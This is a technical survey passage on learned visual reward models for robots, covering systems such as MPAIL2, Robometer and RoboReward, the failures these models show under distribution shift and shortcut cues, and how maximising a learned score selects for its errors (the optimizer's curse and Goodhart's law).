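A video of the whole task contains more information than a picture of its end. MPAIL2, the system that Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues (2026), in *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation*, developed, learns a reward from such recordings without knowing the demonstrator's actions. The reward model takes two consecutive latent states, $z$ and $z'$, and learns to give high values to pairs from the demonstrations $\mathcal D$ and low values to pairs from the robot's own past experience $\mathcal B$:

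$$\max_{r}\; \mathbb E_{\mathcal D}[r(z,z')] - \mathbb E_{\mathcal B}[r(z,z')] - \beta\,\mathrm{GP}(r).$$

The last term, a gradient penalty, limits how steeply the reward can vary. Without it, the network could widen the difference without limit by scaling up its outputs.

An MPPI planner uses this reward at every decision, together with a learned value for what happens beyond the planned steps. All the networks keep training while the robot acts, so the planner's objective keeps changing. If the demonstrations were compared only with the robot's latest attempts, the two sets would become alike as the robot succeeded, and the reward would shrink to a constant, as in the classifier example. Han and colleagues therefore compare the demonstrations with everything the robot has done, including its early failures.

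Using MPAIL2, a real robot arm learned in under 40 minutes to pick up an object and place it, from images of 64 by 64 pixels and without pretraining. At the best saved checkpoint, MPAIL2 succeeded in 82 per cent of trials at this task, 100 per cent at pushing a block and 55 per cent at putting a mug on a plate. An imitation method that also received the demonstrator's actions reached 12, 94 and 34 per cent. By the last checkpoint, MPAIL2's rates had fallen to 68, 62 and 35 per cent. Choosing the best checkpoint required success labels that the robot did not have, and Han and colleagues list a practical stopping rule as an open problem.

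The reward measures resemblance to the demonstrations, so it can respond to any difference, even an incidental one, between them and the robot's own attempts. It also depends on a stable latent state. When the researchers let the reward and value losses train the encoder too, as TD-MPC2 does, the latent state collapsed in four of five runs. While the latent state was collapsed, the reward model could not distinguish demonstrations from the robot's attempts, and total successes fell by more than half. HarmonyDream performed better when the reward loss had more influence on the latent state, but its rewards came from the environment and did not change during training.

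### Robometer: progress and preference in one network

These methods usually need new pictures, comparisons or demonstrations for every task. A vision-language model takes both images and text, so a single reward model can in principle score any task a person can describe. In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) built their reward model on Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct, an openly available vision-language model with four billion parameters.

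In training, Robometer receives an instruction and two videos of eight frames each. Liang and colleagues insert a learned *progress token* after every frame of the first video and one *preference token* after the end of the second. A token is a position in the network's input sequence, and each position can draw only on what comes before it. The progress token after frame 3 therefore depends on the instruction and the first three frames, which lets the model score a task while it is still under way. The preference token comes last and can draw on both videos. Small networks read the internal activations at these tokens and compute three predictions, each with its own loss:

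$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{pref}} + \mathcal L_{\text{prog}} + \mathcal L_{\text{succ}}.$$

The preference loss is a binary cross-entropy on which of two videos shows the task done better. The progress loss is a cross-entropy on how far the task has advanced at each frame, and the success loss is a binary cross-entropy on whether the task is complete. When the robot is acting, the model needs only one video and does not predict a preference.

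For a successful demonstration with $T$ frames, the progress target at frame $t$ is simply $t/T$. Robometer turns it into a two-hot label, as DreamerV3 does with rewards, but with only ten bins between 0 and 1. If each bin covers a tenth of the range, the centres lie at 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. The third of eight frames has the target 3/8 = 0.375, which falls between 0.35 and 0.45. The lower bin gets the weight

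$$\frac{0.45-0.375}{0.45-0.35} = 0.75,$$

and the upper bin gets 0.25. Averaging the two centres with these weights gives back 0.375.

Most robot recordings show successes, and a reward model that has seen only successes has no reason to score failures low. Robometer gets its negatives in three ways:

- **Failed attempts.** The training pair shows a success and a failure, or two attempts of different quality, under the same instruction. The better attempt is the preferred one. An unlabelled failure gets no progress target, because nobody has recorded how far it got.
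- **Wrong instructions.** The two videos show different tasks, and the instruction fits only one of them. The other gets a progress target of 0 on every frame. Half of these pairs come from a single dataset, so that the network cannot solve them by recognising the laboratory.
- **Rewound video.** Part of a successful video plays forwards and then backwards, or only backwards, so that an open drawer appears to close. The progress targets fall as the video rewinds.

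The training set contains 1.06 million trajectories from people and 21 kinds of robot. Training took about two days on four GPUs and ran for 6,500 steps of 64 pairs each. That is 416,000 pairs in all, too few to cover every trajectory.

Robometer's preference loss differs from the Bradley–Terry loss used for human comparisons. The Bradley–Terry loss trains the reward directly, because it predicts the choice from the two clips' rewards. Robometer predicts the preference with a separate small network, so its preference loss can affect the progress score only through the layers that the two predictions share. Liang and colleagues also tried a version with the Bradley–Terry loss, and it ranked attempts much less accurately. They attribute this to that version scoring each video alone, whereas their network can compare the two videos directly.

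### What the target t/T assumes

The target $t/T$ takes almost no compute, but it rises by the same amount every frame, so every later frame of a demonstration is scored as better than every earlier one. In an eight-frame demonstration of a robot opening the middle drawer, the arm approaches in the first four frames, grips the handle in the fifth, and pulls in the last three. The target is already 0.5 at the fourth frame, although the drawer has not moved, so a network can fit the targets up to 0.5 by tracking the arm alone.

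Pauses and differences in speed distort the target too. If the operator hesitates in front of the handle, the progress target keeps rising even though nothing moves. If one operator reaches the handle at frame 2 and another at frame 6, nearly identical pictures get the targets 0.25 and 0.75. The best single prediction is then 0.5, which reflects how long people usually take more than the state of the drawer.

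The end of a recording causes a similar problem, because operators often keep filming after the task is complete. Liang and colleagues watched ten videos from each data source, marked when the task was finished, and set one cutoff per source, typically at 80 to 95 per cent of a video's length. Frames after the cutoff count as complete. For sources whose endings varied too much, they dropped the progress targets and used only comparisons. A single cutoff still mislabels individual videos. If a robot finishes at 70 per cent of a video and the cutoff is 95 per cent, the target at the moment of completion is about 0.74 instead of 1.

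A common test of reward models, *value-order correlation*, has the same weakness. It measures how closely the predicted reward follows the order of frames in successful videos, so a network that only counted frames would get a perfect score. A stricter test checks whether the final scores correctly rank failed, mediocre and successful attempts at the same task. Liang and colleagues measure this with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for a random one. Their comparison on LIBERO-90, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, and on real scenes missing from the training data shows how much the results of the two tests can differ.

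| Robometer trained with | Value-order correlation, LIBERO-90 | Ranking (τ), LIBERO-90 | Ranking (τ), new real scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| progress targets only | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| progress and preferences | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| progress, preferences and failed attempts | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.64 |

A model trained only on progress targets ordered frames in time almost perfectly but ranked attempts poorly on new real scenes. Adding preferences and failures doubled the ranking score. Of the three kinds of negative examples, rewound video mattered most. Removing it lowered the ranking score on new scenes from 0.64 to 0.48, compared with 0.56 without wrong instructions and 0.59 without failed attempts.

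In one example, the full model's progress estimate rises as a robot carries a marker towards a pen holder and drops sharply when the marker falls. Training on comparisons and rewound video had evidently made the estimate depend on more than elapsed time. But on RoboFAC, a dataset of robot failures and corrections, the full model's ranking had a τ of only 0.44. Fine-tuning on that dataset raised it to 0.80.

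On the new scenes, the best RoboReward model reached 0.50. Part of the gap with Robometer may come from RoboReward's coarser five-point scale, since this version of Kendall's τ gives no credit for ties. When trained on RoboReward's data, Robometer still reached 0.55. In a real-robot test of policies trained with each reward, Robometer raised success at taking a bowl out of a dish rack from 20 to 85 per cent, compared with 55 per cent for RoboReward.

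### RoboReward: scoring the final state from 1 to 5

RoboReward labels a whole episode with a score for its final state, not with elapsed time. The score runs from 1 for no relevant change to 5 for meeting every requirement. A 4 means one minor requirement is missing, and a 3 means a major requirement or several requirements are missing. Lee fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-VL with four and eight billion parameters to predict this score from a video and an instruction.

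Many of the training videos come from Open X-Embodiment, a pool of demonstrations from many robotics laboratories, and all of these start with a score of 5. Lee creates lower-scoring examples in two ways. The first keeps the video and changes the instruction. A video of a robot putting a pepper into a pot is a success for its original instruction, a partial success for "place pepper in the shelf", and a failure for "clean the pot on the stove". The language model GPT-5 mini describes the video and plans instructions for which it would deserve scores from 1 to 4, a smaller model writes them, and GPT-5 mini rejects those whose scores do not fit. The second method cuts successful videos short, so that a drawer, for example, is still closed or only partly open at the end. RoboArena, a collection of robot trials scored by people, adds naturally occurring failures. The training set has 45,072 examples.

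RoboRewardBench, the accompanying benchmark, has 2,831 test examples that people have checked. The table gives the average distance between predicted and correct scores for some of the 22 models tested, the newest of which date from December 2025.

| Model | Whole benchmark | RoboArena trials only |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 1.03 |
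| RoboReward 4B | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, before fine-tuning | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B, before fine-tuning | 1.03 | 0.93 |

If the five scores were equally common, always answering 3 would give an error of 1.2. Four of the 22 models had larger errors. The best model did much better than this guess but was still off by two-thirds of a level on average. Its accuracy also varied widely, with an error of 0.10 on one set of pick-and-place videos and 1.39 on videos of a two-armed robot handling a towel.

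The RoboArena column better reflects real failures because its scores come from people who watched robots attempt the task. The rest of the benchmark is mostly demonstrations that were given generated instructions or cut short. GPT-5 mini helped create and filter those examples, and the human checkers saw its reasoning on screen, which may partly explain why GPT-5 mini beats the larger GPT-5. On RoboArena, GPT-5 mini scores below even the untuned 8B Qwen model, and RoboReward's lead over that Qwen model shrinks from 0.23 to 0.08.

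Tests with different training data support the same conclusion. When the 4B model was trained without the generated instructions and shortened videos, its error on the whole benchmark rose from 0.85 to 1.45, but its error on RoboArena stayed at about 0.80. These artificial negatives taught the model to recognise such negatives from many robots, but did not measurably improve its scores for natural failures on the one robot platform that RoboArena covers.

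The scores were still accurate enough to train policies on a real robot arm. With RoboReward 8B as the reward model, success rose from 10 to 80 per cent at opening a drawer and from 5 to 50 per cent at moving a toy monkey onto a towel. Success on the two tasks reached 90 and 75 per cent with human rewards, and 45 and 10 per cent with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. Each figure comes from 20 trials.

### Large Reward Models: three separate scores

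In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Qwen3-VL-8B. One picks which of two frames is closer to the goal, one scores progress from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and one decides whether the task is complete. All three learn from the order of frames in successful videos, and the paper explicitly assumes that later frames show more progress. Wu and colleagues take 11 evenly spaced frames from each video and use their positions as labels. They include no failed attempts or rewound videos to counter the assumption.

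Training reduced their progress model's average error on held-out videos from 0.378 to 0.302. Always answering 0.5 would give a lower error, 0.273, if the test frames are spread as evenly over the 11 levels as the training frames. The completion model's accuracy rose only from 69.2 to 69.4 per cent.

But an inaccurate score can still rank states usefully. On simulated robot attempts, the progress model distinguished states well when checked against the simulator's own signals, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.87 to 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Training a policy in simulation with this model as the reward raised success from 55.6 to 58.9 per cent, compared with 60.7 per cent for the simulator's true reward. The same procedure gave 57.4 per cent with Robometer and 53.4 per cent with RoboReward 8B, the latter slightly below the starting policy. These differences are small,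 and each figure comes from a single trained policy, so another training run could change the order.

The gains were larger on real robots. Wu and colleagues scored 60 recorded attempts at each of four tasks and trained the policy to imitate the better ones. Success rose from 47 to 62 per cent at opening a drawer, and from 8 to 88 per cent at pulling a tissue from its box. With scores from the original Qwen3-VL, success reached 95 per cent on the tissue task but fell to 18 per cent on drawer opening.

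In all these experiments, the vision-language model scored images that a camera or simulator had produced. Using such a model inside a decision-time planner would take far more computing time. Wu and colleagues measured about 0.36 seconds per progress score. PlaNet evaluates 120,000 predicted rewards to choose a single movement, and computing that many scores one at a time would take 12 hours at that speed.

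## How visual reward models fail outside their training data

A reward model can score an image wrongly even before a planner or policy optimises its output. The usual cause is *distribution shift*, a difference between the inputs a model was trained on and those it has to score. In the drawer task, this can happen in three ways. Someone may move the camera or draw the curtains, so that the same open drawer produces different pixels. The robot may do something that no demonstration contains, such as pulling the drawer right out of the cabinet. The robot's policy may also improve, so that clumsy failures disappear and the reward model has to score a different mix of attempts.

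These are visual shift, behavioural shift and policy-induced shift. If a policy π reaches state $s$ with frequency $d_\pi(s)$, the probability of seeing image $o$ is

$$p(o) = \sum_s p(o \mid s)\, d_\pi(s).$$

Visual shift changes $p(o \mid s)$, the way a state looks to the camera. Behavioural shift changes $d_\pi(s)$, how often the policy visits each state, because a new robot or policy reaches states that the demonstrators did not. In policy-induced shift, $d_\pi(s)$ keeps changing while the policy learns, often because of the reward model's scores.

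### The same behaviour in a different-looking scene

In *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) altered only the camera angle or the lighting in videos of experts completing tasks. An ideal reward would not have changed, because the execution was the same. The table shows the percentage change in four learned rewards.

| Change to the video | VIPER | Diffusion Reward | ReWiND | DiTaR |
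|---|---|---|---|---|
| camera turned 8°, simulation | 40.9 | 44.7 | 55.0 | 28.3 |
| camera turned 8°, real videos | 16.1 | 34.7 | 30.0 | 4.3 |
| heavy lighting change, simulation | 49.7 | 39.3 | 30.1 | 19.4 |
| heavy lighting change, real videos | 29.5 | 21.0 | 10.2 | 1.6 |

VIPER and Diffusion Reward measure how well a video fits the predictions of a generative model, and ReWiND predicts progress. DiTaR, the paper's own method, is designed to separate changes that matter to the task from other visual changes and score only the former. Its training videos were more varied than those of the other methods, which may account for part of its lead. ReWiND's reward also rose by 19 per cent when the researchers cut the real videos into chunks and shuffled the chunks, even though the robot no longer appeared to carry out the task in order.

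A change in predicted reward does not always lead to a worse decision. If the new lighting turns every predicted reward $\hat r$ into $k\hat r + b$, with $k$ positive, plans of equal length keep their ranking and the planner picks the same one. The constant $b$ matters when episodes vary in length. If an episode ends as soon as the drawer opens, a positive $b$ adds reward for every step the robot waits before opening it.

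In *Adapting Image-based RL Policies via Predicted Rewards*, Wang, Fang and Hager (2024) found roughly this straight-line pattern when they put videos behind a simulated walking body. For the same underlying states, the predicted rewards became noisier and more conservative but still rose with the true reward. The team therefore used the predictor to adapt the policy. After training both in the original scene, they froze the predictor and let the policy keep learning in the new scene from predicted rewards alone. The policy acted directly in the environment, without a learned dynamics model.

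On six control tasks with the harder video backgrounds, adapting the policy with predicted rewards raised the average score from 371 to 530. The score for balancing a pole rose most, from 303 to 860. A rival method that adapted the policy in the new scene through a self-supervised task, without rewards, averaged only 336, so extra experience of the scene does not explain the gain. For a target-reaching policy moved from simulation to a real robot arm, the same adaptation raised the success rate from 52 to 68 per cent.

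According to Wang and colleagues, a reward predictor can transfer better than a policy because a policy's errors accumulate over an episode. A wrong action takes the robot to an unfamiliar state, where further errors are likely. Reinforcement learning can average out random errors in a reward, but not consistent ones. At running with the harder backgrounds, adaptation lowered the score from 171 to 154. In a second benchmark that varied the background, colours and camera, adaptation helped most at the second-highest level of distraction, where 50,000 steps raised the score by 70 per cent. It helped less at the highest level because the reward predictions had become less accurate.

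### Pretrained encoders did not solve visual shift

*The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Pre-Trained Visual Representations for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schneider, Krug and colleagues, 2024) tests whether an encoder trained on large collections of photographs copes better with new colours and objects. It uses two agents: DreamerV3, which trains in imagination, and TD-MPC2, which plans at decision time. The study replaces most of each agent's image encoder with a frozen, pretrained network and trains only one linear layer on top.

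The agents trained on 80 per cent of the colours, sizes and object arrangements in ten tasks and were tested on the rest. Agents that learned their encoders from scratch scored best on average, even on the unseen variants. An encoder pretrained on images from the tasks also did worse than one learned from scratch, so the difference between pretraining photographs and task images cannot fully explain the pretrained encoders' lower scores.

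Errors in the reward head may explain more of the failure than errors in the dynamics model. Schneider and colleagues measured both on a pendulum task and compared them with the agents' scores on unseen variants of the control tasks. Agents with larger reward errors scored lower, with a correlation of −0.66. The correlation for dynamics errors was only −0.22 and could easily have arisen by chance. Latent states learned from scratch grouped situations with similar rewards, while those from pretrained encoders mixed high and low rewards. This fits the evidence from HarmonyDream that the reward head works better when the reward loss helps shape the latent state.

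The test favours learning from scratch in one respect, because an agent that sees 80 per cent of the colours during training has many chances to learn that colour does not matter. Pretraining might help more for a robot trained in a single kitchen, which has no such chances. Among the pretrained networks, those with more varied training data performed better on the unseen variants.

### Failures that no demonstration contains

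Demonstrations cover only some of the states a robot can reach. *GIFT* (2026) points out that a reward fitted to those states may assign arbitrary or misleading values to the others.

*RoboFailAtlas* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested general robot reward models on simulated attempts by a robot policy at 50 tasks. It used the area under the ROC curve to measure how well each model's final score separated successes from failures. RoboReward 8B was close to chance at 0.52, RoboReward 4B reached 0.54, and Robometer reached 0.75. A model the researchers trained on attempts from the same collection reached 0.995.

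Both the simulated scenes and the kinds of failure may have been unfamiliar to the general models, and the comparison does not separate the two effects. The figure of 0.995 does not measure generalisation, because the training and test attempts came from the same tasks, simulator and policy. The comparison does show how much a reward model's accuracy can depend on whether its training data included failures like the ones it has to judge.

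A real-robot experiment separates the two differences more clearly. In *The Right Kind of Wrong*, Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj (2026) ran Robometer on a failed attempt to pour the contents of a cup into a box. Human annotators gave the attempt partial credit of 0.4, but Robometer's progress score climbed to 0.77, apparently because the cup moved as it would in a successful pour. Liang and colleagues use Robometer to detect failures by checking for drops or stalls in its progress score, and these checks miss a failure if the score climbs throughout.

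### Rewarding the cue instead of the success

*Shortcut learning* means that a model performs well on its usual test data by relying on the wrong evidence. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) formally defines it for robot policies, and the definition also applies to reward models. It splits an image into a part $U$ that matters to the task and a cue $Z$ that does not matter but occurs together with $U$ in training.

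Suppose that every successful drawer video ends with the arm pulled back, and every failed one ends with the arm still at the handle. Let $U$ be 1 if the drawer is open and $Z$ be 1 if the arm is back. The reward model

$$\hat r = wU + (1-w)Z$$

then fits every training video perfectly for any $w$ between 0 and 1. At $w = 1$ it has learned the task, and at $w = 0$ it has learned the position of the arm. A robot that pulls its arm back without opening the drawer earns $1 - w$, and nothing in the training data determines that number. Blurring the images would not help, since the arm remains visible. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) makes the general point that a degraded image can still contain a highly predictive shortcut. The remedy has to break the correlation, for example with videos in which the arm pulls back from a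 closed drawer.

Robometer showed an error of this kind when Thiruvenkadam and colleagues tested it on stacking cups. Some cups were already stacked, and the model predicted about 0.5 progress before the robot had moved any. The researchers then used the score to improve a robot policy through reinforcement learning on the real arm. The policy's success rate fell from 45 to 5 per cent, even though the reward also included a human's judgment of whether each attempt succeeded. Across three tasks, policies trained with the original Robometer succeeded 40 per cent of the time on average. Fine-tuning Robometer on a few failures per task raised the average to between 60 and 73 per cent, depending on where the failures came from.

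An earlier image-based study, *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020), found the same pattern in small grid worlds. Its reward models, trained on an expert's moves to reproduce the true reward, matched it closely in the training environment but differed greatly from it in a changed one. One model would have rewarded the agent for going to an object that destroyed the goal.

### Tien et al.: accurate preferences, poor policies

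*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* is the most detailed study of shortcuts in preference learning. Its reward models were given numerical features such as joint angles, velocities and distances, not pixels. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) recorded 324 attempts by an expert policy, making it act at random between 0 and 100 per cent of the time. They used the simulator's true reward to label the better attempt in each of the 52,326 possible pairs. They trained a small network on these preferences, then used reinforcement learning to train a policy on the network's output for a million steps.

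| Task | Correct on unseen pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward scored the bad policy above the good one, so weak reinforcement learning did not cause the failure. The feeding robot had learned to reduce the signed distance between the spoon and the mouth instead of the absolute distance. Almost every recorded attempt approached from the front, where the two are equal. The signed distance keeps falling behind the head, so the robot moved its spoon there. In the reaching task, high speed was slightly correlated with high reward in the training examples, and the robot folded its arm and spun far faster than in any of them.

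Removing features that had no effect on the true reward improved performance on the reaching task almost in proportion to the number removed. It did not help with feeding, because the feature the model misused, the signed distance, was relevant to the task. A camera image contains far more irrelevant detail than these feature lists, and nobody can simply delete that detail.

In another test, which resembles blocking a camera's view, Tien and colleagues trained reward models for a robot feeding task with and without information about where the food had gone. The policy trained on the reward model with this information succeeded 97 per cent of the time. The policy trained on the one without it succeeded 4 per cent of the time, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A policy trained on the true reward still succeeded 99 per cent of the time without the information,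 so its absence ruined the reward model but did not prevent a policy from learning the task.

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) distinguishes this kind of error from *goal misgeneralisation*, in which the policy learns a shortcut. In the game CoinRun, for example, the coin always lay at the right end of the level during training, and agents learned to run right instead of fetching the coin. In the experiments by Tien and colleagues, the learned reward already contained the shortcut.

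### A reward model that fits only its own policy

Policy-induced shift can hide a reward model's errors, because the policy trained alongside the model may no longer visit the states that the model scores inaccurately. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues tested for this in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) by freezing a finished reward model and training a new policy on it from scratch.

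Their main test used HalfCheetah, a simulated running body, and 2,000 synthetic comparisons between short clips. The reward model received measurements of the body and its actions, not images. The researchers varied how long the first policy trained while the comparisons were being collected, from one million to eight million steps in total. As this training got longer, the first policy improved but the new policies got worse. With eight million steps, nearly all the clips showed good running. McKinney and colleagues suggest that the reward model had therefore learned little about how to score the stumbling of a policy early in training.

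Another experiment used a grid world with two rooms, where the agent was rewarded for staying in one of them. The first policy seldom entered the other room, so the reward model had little data about it and sometimes predicted high rewards there by mistake. Some new policies earned almost no true reward. Averaging five reward models removed the problem in this environment. In a smaller grid with one room, training the first policy for longer did no clear harm to new ones.

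Neither experiment used pixels, but the researchers point to similar failures in the 2018 work on Atari games, where the reward model did use them. MPAIL2 guards against the same gap by keeping the robot's early failures in its comparison data.

*When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows policy-induced shift in images in an experiment where the reward model played no part in training. A simulated arm had to place a cube in a tray, and a fixed vision-language model judged success from the final image. The controller learned only from attempts that the simulator had confirmed as successful. In one kind of failure, called a hover, the gripper still held the cube above the tray floor.

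| | No training | Refitted to all attempts | Refitted to successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that succeeded | 66.8% | 66.7% | 97.0% |
| Attempts that ended in a hover | 15.9% | 17.6% | 1.8% |
| Hovers that the judge accepted | 31.1% | 41.4% | 50.0% |
| Attempts that ended in an accepted hover | 5.0% | 7.2% | 0.9% |

Training on successes made undetected hovers rarer, but the judge missed a larger share of the hovers that remained. This was mostly because the share of hovers below the tray's rim rose from 31 per cent to 53 per cent. From the low front camera, the rim can hide the gap under a cube held just above the floor. In a separate test, the judge accepted 148 of 160 hovers below the rim and none of 160 above it.

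Part of the effect comes from the controller's design. It uses the same height settings whether it releases the cube or keeps holding it, so learning to release lower also makes it hover lower. Refitting the controller to all attempts, good and bad, produced about half of the increase in missed hovers. The main result comes from one judge, one task and one camera, and a neural policy might behave differently.

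### Why held-out accuracy misses these errors

Developers usually test a reward model on demonstrations they held back from training. If a certain kind of image makes up 0.1 per cent of the test set, a model that gets every such image wrong loses 0.1 percentage points of accuracy. But the share of these images in the test set doesn't determine their share of what a robot's camera sees later. If they make up half of what the camera sees, the model is wrong half the time.

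The first percentage is often zero for held-out demonstrations. They come from the same cameras and rooms as the training videos, so they contain no visual shift. They show mostly successes, so they contain few new failures, and they were recorded before the policy began to learn. Testing on them also fails to reveal shortcuts, because the cue accompanies success just as it did in training. For the same reason, low training error alone does not guarantee a good policy, as a theorem in the next section shows.

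A more accurate model can still learn a worse reward. When Tien and colleagues added noise to the preferences, some models with 99.5 per cent validation accuracy produced worse policies than models with 98.5 per cent. They also compared a larger and a smaller reward network using EPIC, which measures the distance between reward functions and ignores differences that cannot affect the best policy. The larger network was closer to the true reward on the training data (0.21 against 0.23) but further from it on the states that the trained policies visited (0.71 against 0.60).

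Adding failures to the test set helps only if they include the kinds that the reward model mistakes for successes. Guan and colleagues had first checked their judge on a fixed set of deliberately varied failures, and from the front camera it accepted none of them. But every hover in that set was above the rim, so the check did not cover hovers in other positions.

Thiruvenkadam and colleagues built a test from 250 real attempts by two other robot policies, which people scored with partial credit. They then compared each reward model's ranking accuracy on a task with the success rate of the policy trained on it. Over 15 pairs of reward model and task, the correlation was 0.40, but with so few pairs the true value could be anywhere from slightly negative to strongly positive. The test was enough to identify the original Robometer as a bad reward for cup stacking, but not to reliably rank the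 better rewards.

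## Why maximising a learned score selects its errors

A held-out test measures a reward model's error on images chosen without regard to their scores, whereas a planner picks the plan with the highest score. If a plan's score is its true value plus an error, a plan can come out on top because its value is high or because its error is. Selection alone therefore makes the winner's error positive on average, even when the errors of all the candidates average zero, so the chosen plan tends to look better than it is.

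### Three hundred equally good plans

Suppose a planner samples 300 plans that would all work equally well. Their true value is 0, and the score of each is off by an independent draw from a standard normal distribution. The winning score is then simply the largest of 300 random errors. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a formula for the expected maximum of $n$ such draws:

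$$\mathbb E[\max] \approx (0.2069 \ln\ln n + 0.942)^4 .$$

With 300 plans, the winner looks 2.88 standard deviations better than it is. The gap is 0.85 for three plans and 4.12 for 30,000. It keeps growing slowly as the number of candidates increases.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect for business decisions. Even if the estimate for each alternative is unbiased, meaning right on average, the estimate for the chosen alternative is too high on average.

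One network scores all the plans, so their errors are not independent. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the winner's expected error is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$, because the part of the error that all plans share cannot affect which one wins. A correlation of 0.75 reduces the expected error from 2.88 to 1.44. But neighbouring plans usually share more error than distant ones, and this can hurt a planner that searches in rounds. CEM, for example, samples each new round near the previous winners, where the errors are probably positive.

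### Plans that differ in value

When all plans are equally good, the planner overestimates the value of the plan it picks but loses nothing by picking it. Real differences between the plans reduce the disappointment, because the best plan then often scores highest due to its true value rather than its error. Smith and Winkler simulated three alternatives whose true values lie a distance Δ apart, again with standard normal errors. The table uses their 2007 correction because the disappointments printed in their paper were too low.

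| Δ | Best alternative wins | Expected disappointment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.54 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.21 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.07 |

With many plans, it is easier to treat the true values as random too. Let the true value $V$ and the error $E$ be independent and normal with mean 0 and variances $\sigma_V^2$ and $\sigma_E^2$. A plan with score $s$ then has the expected true value

$$\mathbb E[V \mid V+E=s] = \frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2+\sigma_E^2}\, s ,$$

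and the rest of the score is error. If the two variances are equal, half of any winning score is error. The next table applies this to the best of 300 plans whose true values have a standard deviation of 1.

| Standard deviation of errors | Winning score | True value of winner | Error of winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 4.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 9.1 | 0.9 | 8.2 |

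The least accurate reward model produces the highest score and the worst plan. Still, searching more plans improves the result in every row. With an error standard deviation of 1, going from 300 to 30,000 plans raises both the winner's error and its true value from 2.0 to 2.9. Selection among normal, independent errors makes the winner's score overstate its true value, but it doesn't cause overoptimisation, where more search lowers the true value.

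Dependence between value and error can change that. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extend the formula to errors that have a covariance $c$ with the true value. The fraction becomes

$$\frac{\sigma_V^2+c}{\sigma_V^2+\sigma_E^2+2c}.$$

The assumption that true values vary more than errors keeps the fraction positive. Without it, the fraction can be negative. For example, if the errors have a standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of −0.75 with the true value, the fraction is −0.25, and searching harder makes the chosen plan worse from the start.

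Smith and Winkler propose shrinking each score by Bayes' rule before comparing plans. With independent normal errors, this means multiplying the score by the fraction above. If the fraction is the same for every plan, the prediction is no longer inflated, but the ranking and the planner's choice stay the same. The choice can change only if some scores are less reliable than others. For example, a score of 4 with an error deviation of 2 shrinks to 0.8, while a score of 3 with an error deviation of 0.5 shrinks to 2.4. The planner therefore needs an estimate of each score's uncertainty.

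### One large error can remove the whole gain

Normally distributed errors are rarely very large, but a neural network may be accurate on almost every input and very wrong on a few. Suppose 300 plans have standard normal true values, and the reward model scores 299 of them perfectly but gives the remaining one, chosen at random, 20 points too many. That plan almost always gets the highest score, yet its expected true value is 0, no better than a plan picked at random. The errors in this example have a standard deviation of about 1.15. If they were normally distributed with the same standard deviation, the highest-scoring plan would have an expected true value of 1.9.

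The effect of selecting for high scores depends on how quickly large errors become rare. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential function of $x$. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies a planner that accepts only plans scoring above a threshold, as that threshold rises. If the errors are independent of the true values and have a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected true value of the accepted plans returns to the average over all plans. If the errors are independent but their tail falls faster than any exponential, and true values have no upper limit, the expected true value of the accepted plans grows without limit.

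According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. If the errors are normally distributed, the correlation between score and true value among the top plans fades very slowly. If they follow a power law with a thicker tail than that of the true values, the correlation can turn negative. For power-law errors of this kind, they suggest never selecting a smaller share of candidates than $\sqrt{\rho^{-2}-1}$, where ρ is the overall correlation between score and true value. With a correlation of 0.99, the smallest share would be the top 14 per cent. Picking the single best of 300 would require a correlation above 0.99999.

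Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two language reward models. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each model, scored 16,000 model-written texts with one of them, and ran an adversarial search for high-scoring text. The rewards for model-written text were close to normally distributed. The random sequences gave an ambiguous result for one model, and the adversarial search found only modest rewards. These results suggest that the errors are light-tailed but do not prove it, and images may differ from text.

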